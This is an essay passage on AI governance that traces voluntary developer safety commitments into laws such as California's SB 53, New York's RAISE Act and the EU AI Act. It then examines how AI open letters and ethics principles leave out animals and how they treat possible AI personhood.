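Company frameworks and accords assign at least some tasks. Lists of principles, such as those from Asilomar, depend more on developers' personal commitment to them. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that relying on principles works in medicine for reasons that don't apply to AI. Doctors broadly share the aim of helping the patient, while a developer also has to serve an employer who wants a profit. Medicine also has a long professional history and tested ways of turning principles into practice. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose her licence or face a lawsuit, whereas training a language model requires no licence.

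Mittelstadt's argument shows that medicine's success with principles is a poor reason to expect the same in AI, but it leaves open whether principles could still be useful. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this more directly. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short stories, each ending in an ethical decision about software. They told some of the participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists. The researchers observed no effect of the code on the participants' decisions.

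This result should be read cautiously because the participants were making imaginary decisions alone. A real engineer can show the code of ethics to her manager when she refuses to do something, and colleagues may back her up. A study of this size could also have missed a small effect. Still, the result casts doubt on the hope that showing developers a list of principles is enough to make them behave better.

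### From promise to law

Supporters of voluntary texts reply that promises prepare the way for law, because companies try out a practice and legislators, seeing that it is feasible, then require it of everyone. The companies' own texts support this view. In 2023 they told the White House that they would keep their commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

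California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require the biggest developers to do some of what they had previously promised.

| Law | When it applies | Largest fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | From January 2026 | $1 million per violation | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The state attorney general |
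| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of a company promise becoming a legal duty. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and most of the Seoul signatories followed. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover, among other things, the protection of model weights, which was the weakest of the White House promises. In the EU, developers can meet their duties by signing a code of practice, under which they give their framework to the EU's AI Office.

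California also dealt with the problem that Gemini 2.5 Pro had exposed. A large developer must publish its report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model, and must include the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. If this law had applied in March 2025, Google would have needed a legal justification for publishing its report 22 days late. It might have argued that an "experimental" release did not count, because the law exempts models that a company shares mainly to develop or evaluate them.

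The law does much less to enforce the promise to stop than the promises to publish. SB 53 does not forbid companies to release a model that is too dangerous. In 2025 New York's legislature voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban out of the bill before signing it. The promise to stop, the most demanding one made in Seoul, is therefore still mostly voluntary in the United States, where most of the signatories with frontier models are based. European law goes further. It requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks, and it allows the Commission to order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

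California's approach also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible, because each company writes its own framework and risks a fine if it violates it. A company can hardly violate a framework that says "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause". Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. They also found that the separate framework Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with the Californian law was less comprehensive than its existing voluntary policy.

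The fines also differ. The largest Californian fine for a single violation is $1 million, which a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in every 26 minutes or so, so it is unlikely to change the company's plans. The largest European fine for the same company would be $600 million. Bad publicity and investigations may worry companies more than the American fines do.

It is also unclear how much the promises contributed to these laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the White House commitments, though its rules for general-purpose models came later. California's legislators had more to build on because they could cite frameworks that companies had already written. Anthropic would have had difficulty arguing that the requirement was impractical, since it had been publishing such a policy for two years.

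The American laws may not last. Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"* reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 stands unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. Trump's administration also wants Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome" national standard. If that standard replaced the state laws without requiring frameworks, American companies would again be bound mainly by their own promises and European Union rules.

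## Animals and other non-human beings in the letters

Many signatories of the open letters want AI to be beneficial, which requires deciding whose benefit counts. The drafters have nearly always had people in mind, not animals. A company could likewise keep every promise it made to the White House or in Seoul without considering animals.

### Whose benefit?

The table lists the beneficiaries that drafters named in the main letters about AI in general.

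| Text | Who benefits | Any mention of animals? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, research letter (2015) | Society, through "the societal benefit of AI" | No |
| Future of Life Institute, Asilomar principles (2017) | "As many people as possible" and "all of humanity" | No, apart from a phrase about "the history of life on Earth" |
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter (2023) | "All", in the phrase "the clear benefit of all" | No; the "nonhuman minds" are machines |
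| Center for AI Safety, sentence on extinction (2023) | Nobody by name | No |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) | Nobody by name in the demand itself; the dangers listed include human rights violations | None of its examples of red lines concerns animals |
| Future of Life Institute, Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Nobody by name, but the harms listed are harms to people | No |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) | "Humanity" | No |

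Some of these phrases could cover animals if read literally. "All" might include them, and other species can go extinct too. But the pause letter opens with risks to "society and humanity", and the abstract of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 research priorities refers to "unprecedented benefits to humanity". *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter written by employees in July 2026, opens with a "dramatically better future" and doesn't specify whose.

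### What AI does to animals

The philosopher Peter Singer and his co-author Yip Fai Tse made the fullest case against this omission in 2022. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many animals can feel pain and pleasure.
2. If a being can feel, its interests count morally.
3. AI already affects such animals and will soon affect far more of them.
4. An account of beneficial AI that considers only people is therefore incomplete.

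There is good evidence that vertebrates have feelings such as pain. Their nervous systems resemble ours, and painkillers reduce their signs of pain. Octopuses behave in ways that are hard to explain unless they have feelings too, and some countries protect crabs and lobsters by law. The evidence for insects and most other invertebrates is much weaker.

Singer and Tse's second step relies on a principle of equal consideration. If a cut hurts a pig as much as it hurts a person, both have a similar interest in avoiding it, and we should give those interests equal weight. The principle does not imply that a pig's life is as valuable as a person's, because a person may have much more to lose by dying. Many readers will reject equal consideration, but the conclusion follows as long as animals' interests count for something.

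The third step is a factual claim, and farming is its most important example. Software on some farms monitors the animals' temperature, weight, sounds and growth, and recommends medicine, extra feed or killing. It could help the animals by catching disease early, but Singer and Tse expect farmers in a competitive market to use the gain to crowd more animals together.

Suppose 5 per cent of a farm's 100,000 chickens die before slaughter, and new software halves that rate. The farmer then keeps 120,000 chickens in the same sheds. Deaths fall from 5,000 to 3,000, so the software company can advertise improved welfare, even though the farm now holds 20,000 more birds and their conditions are worse. Cheaper production also makes it harder for plant-based and cultivated meat to compete, although other companies use AI to improve those products.

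Vehicles affect animals without anyone intending it. Singer and Tse cite estimates that cars kill 89 to 340 million birds a year in the United States, and about 40,000 medium-sized and large mammals in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. A self-driving car with good cameras could notice an animal and brake sooner than a person can. But in 2022 Singer and Tse found no sign that manufacturers were trying to protect any animals except dogs, cats and those big enough to damage the car.

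AI may do a lot of good for animals used in research. Laboratories in the European Union used roughly 850,000 animals in a year to test chemicals for toxicity, and a program that predicts toxicity could replace some of those tests.

AI can also affect animals through what it tells people. Singer and Tse questioned Delphi, a research prototype trained on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations. Delphi classified killing a dog, a cat or a fish as wrong, but killing a chicken, a pig, a cow or a shrimp as okay. Pigs don't obviously suffer less than cats, so the difference presumably came from the eating habits of the people who supplied the judgements. The answers show that training a model on people's opinions can also give it their inconsistencies, though a few questions to an early prototype can't show how today's frontier models would answer.

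Factory farms raise and kill more than 70 billion mammals and birds a year, and nearly 100 billion fish. Singer and Tse conclude that AI will probably affect tens or even hundreds of billions of animals annually. This is partly a forecast because it assumes that AI will become common on factory farms within a decade or two. Even if their estimate is ten times too high, AI would still affect more animals each year than there are people alive.

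A company in New Zealand was developing a drone that would find possums, which damage the country's forests, and drop poison on them without a human operator. The drone would search for a target that fits a description and kill it, much like the armed quadcopter in the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons. None of the three texts on autonomous weapons covers it, because the signatories were concerned only with weapons that kill people.

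### Oversight or decision?

Like most writing on the ethics of AI, the open letters pay little attention to animals. Singer and Tse reviewed 68 statements of AI ethics by governments, companies and other organisations, and found only two that covered animals, both by referring to "sentient beings". Of the 71 university courses they also reviewed, one touched on wildlife conservation and none covered the welfare of individual animals.

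*From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe* (Baum and Owe, 2023) reports a similar result from an independent survey, in which 8 of 84 sets of AI principles addressed non-humans. The count is higher partly because "non-humans" here includes the natural environment and AI systems. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the survey, *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, states that the other 76 sets gave no attention to non-humans.

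People may leave animals out because they deny that animals matter for their own sake or because they don't think of them. Owe drew this distinction in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021). Baum and Owe think animals were left out mostly because people didn't think of them, and hope the omission will prove "a temporary oversight".

In the 2018 draft of the European Union's guidelines on trustworthy AI, the EU's expert group wrote that avoiding harm could include avoiding harm to "the environment and animals". In the final version of 2019, the group removed the word "animals" from that principle and asked instead for consideration of "the natural environment and all living beings". The new wording is broader and vaguer, but it still covers animals, and the group kept a question about the risk to them in the attached checklist.

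Other official texts are uneven:

- The Montréal Declaration of 2018 would let people use AI to pursue their preferences as long as they do not harm "other sentient beings".
- UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI refers to animal welfare in its preamble.
- Serbia's 2023 guidelines require AI to be in harmony with the wellbeing of "humans, animals and the environment". Their glossary refers to the pain, fear and stress that animals may feel.
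- The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains nothing of substance about animals, although an EU treaty requires lawmakers to pay "full regard" to animal welfare in their policies on technology.
- The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists risk to "non-human welfare" among systemic risks.

The last of these may matter most, because developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. However, none of these references gives much detail on how to protect animals from AI.

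When the Future of Life Institute drafted its texts of 2015 and 2017, none of these official examples existed and there was little academic work on AI and animals, so its drafters probably overlooked animals rather than deciding to leave them out. Alternatively, a principle on animals may have missed the 90 per cent threshold at Asilomar.

By 2026 there was less excuse for leaving out animals. The Pro-Human AI Declaration has 33 principles, on subjects as specific as bailouts for AI companies, and official wording it could have copied had existed for eight years. Still, it would be unfair to read its title as a verdict on animals.

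 It would be fairer to say that the coalition was defending people against replacement by machines, and that animals never entered into that contest.

### Reasons to speak only of people

The practical defence of leaving animals out is that a narrow aim attracts more signatories. Almost everyone agrees that AI should benefit humanity, whereas a clause about farm animals might put off a senator from a pig-farming state. This defence works well for letters with one specific request. A clause about hens would have been out of place in the October 2026 letter on containing models that can hack, or in the 2023 sentence on extinction, which was only 22 words long. The defence is weaker for texts like the Asilomar principles, whose signatories set out what AI is for. A phrase as vague as "all sentient beings" would also deter few signatories, since even a pig farmer could accept it.

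Singer and Tse themselves accept a version of this defence. Tens of millions of crabs cross the roads of Christmas Island during their yearly migration, and a short drive can kill hundreds. It might be right to program a car not to drive over them, but few people would buy a car that wouldn't take them home, and less scrupulous manufacturers would win the market. Singer and Tse conclude that ethical standards for commercial products can't be too far above those of the customers. They would start with animals that a car can easily recognise.

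Another defence is that human values already include care for animals. The Asilomar signatories wanted AI to align with "human values", and polls around the world suggest that people care about animals' wellbeing. If so, an AI system that learned human values would learn to care about animals too, so nobody would need to mention them.

Factory farming is a severe test of that claim. Many caged hens can't fully spread their wings. Breeders have made broiler chickens grow so fast that the birds spend their last weeks in chronic pain. Most people buy eggs and meat produced this way, though most would say they oppose cruelty.

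What an AI system learned about people's values would depend on the evidence it used. For example, a shopper might tell a pollster that animal welfare matters to her, but buy a £5 chicken every week instead of a £9 one from a better farm. A system would conclude from her answer that she cares about chickens, but from her purchases that a decent life for a chicken is worth less than £4 to her. The 2015 research priorities suggested inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, which is closer to relying on her purchases.

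A shopper's receipts don't fully show what she values. She may be short of money, or may not know how the cheaper chicken lived. Defenders of "human values" can reply that they mean the values people would hold if they were well informed and had thought about it. Those values might well include concern for animals, but this is a different aim from the one the signatories endorsed, and developers would need a way to work out what those values are.

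The remaining defence is that humans have a special moral status. Thomas Aquinas and Immanuel Kant held versions of this view, and many religious signatories of recent letters presumably do too. Baum and Owe reply that humans are part of nature and that other species also have preferences, feel pleasure and pain, and can have lives worth living. Someone who believes humans have special status can accept all of this and still hold that humans matter more.

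Animals can still matter even if people matter more. If a farmed animal's suffering counted for only a thousandth of a person's, the suffering of 70 billion animals would still count for as much as that of 70 million people. The fraction is invented, as were the probabilities in some arguments about extinction, but 70 billion is a rough count of the animals that farms kill each year. Anyone defending the omission of animals from the letters would have to give their suffering almost no weight. Singer and Tse note that even some philosophers who firmly reject animal rights think factory farming is indefensible.

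### What a better text would ask for

Baum and Owe propose their own principle, that the main objective of AI must be to enhance the flourishing of "all sentient life and the natural environment", now and in the future. They also think that "AI for people" is a good project name, but that "AI for the world" or "AI for the universe" would be better.

Their principle includes the beings that others left out, but it is as hard to break as the Asilomar principle on shared benefit. Its two aims can also conflict. The New Zealand drone protects a forest by poisoning possums, so it serves the natural environment at the expense of sentient life. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) surveys many theories of why non-humans might be valuable for their own sake. People who hold different theories would disagree about that drone, because some value each animal that can suffer and others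 value the ecosystem as a whole.

Some demands are more specific. Singer and Tse want AI systems to detect when they have harmed an animal, record it and report it to people outside the company, such as regulators and animal protection groups. A self-driving car could log each collision with an animal. Compliance is easy to check for collisions with deer, but harder for collisions with frogs that the cameras barely detect. In 2025 advocates for animals proposed that the EU amend its AI Act to ban systems that worsen the wellbeing of animals used for food, clothing or experiments. The ban would cover the software on the invented farm, provided that regulators measured crowding as well as deaths.

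Developers would also have to find out what animals want, which is hard because animals can't answer questions or report problems. A person can switch off a machine, which protects her and shows its developers that something was wrong, but animals can't. Baum and Owe warn that methods for learning human values from behaviour may not transfer easily to other species. Singer and Tse are more hopeful. They suggest that AI could learn to interpret animals' sounds, movements, heart rates and hormone levels, but they want independent experts to judge the results, because a farmer has a financial interest in finding that the hens are content.

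Including more beings also takes more computing. If a self-driving car compared every combination of animals it might hit or miss, ten animals would give it 1,024 outcomes (2¹⁰), and twenty would give it more than a million. It may have less than a second to decide. Engineers would use shortcuts, such as braking for anything above a certain size, so the computing demands justify starting with larger animals but not ignoring animals altogether.

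### Could a machine deserve protection?

Signatories have also addressed the status of AI systems, which might one day be sentient. In 2017 those who endorsed the Asilomar principles called for research into what "legal and ethical status" AI should have. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has since opposed legal personhood for AI systems under the heading "No AI Personhood", adding that developers should not design them "such that they deserve personhood". The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the pause letter, has called for a global ban on legal personhood for AI.

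Legal personhood and the capacity to suffer are separate. A company is a legal person that can own property and sue, even though it feels nothing. The law does not treat cows as persons although they feel pain, but a growing number of countries give animals a status between person and thing. A government could therefore refuse AI systems personhood and still forbid people to mistreat them, if it ever had reason to think they could suffer.

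There is also a good argument against AI personhood that doesn't depend on consciousness. If an AI system were a legal person, the company that deployed it could blame the system for any harm and avoid paying. The declaration has another principle against using AI as a "liability shield".

The clause against designing systems that deserve personhood makes sense only if such systems are possible. If a company built one by accident, the first half of the principle would require the law to deny it a status that it deserved under the second half. The coalition could sensibly reply that developers should therefore avoid building such a system, but nobody yet knows which designs to avoid, and the declaration contains no test.

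Another of its principles is that an AI system should not "claim experiences it lacks". Developers can easily train a model to deny having any experiences, but its denials would then not be evidence either way. The same is true of a model trained to claim feelings.

The signatures are weak evidence of support for these particular clauses. In the copy of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on the Future of Life Institute's website, signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. Susan Rice and Steve Bannon may have signed out of concern about jobs or children, and may have no view on whether a machine could deserve rights.
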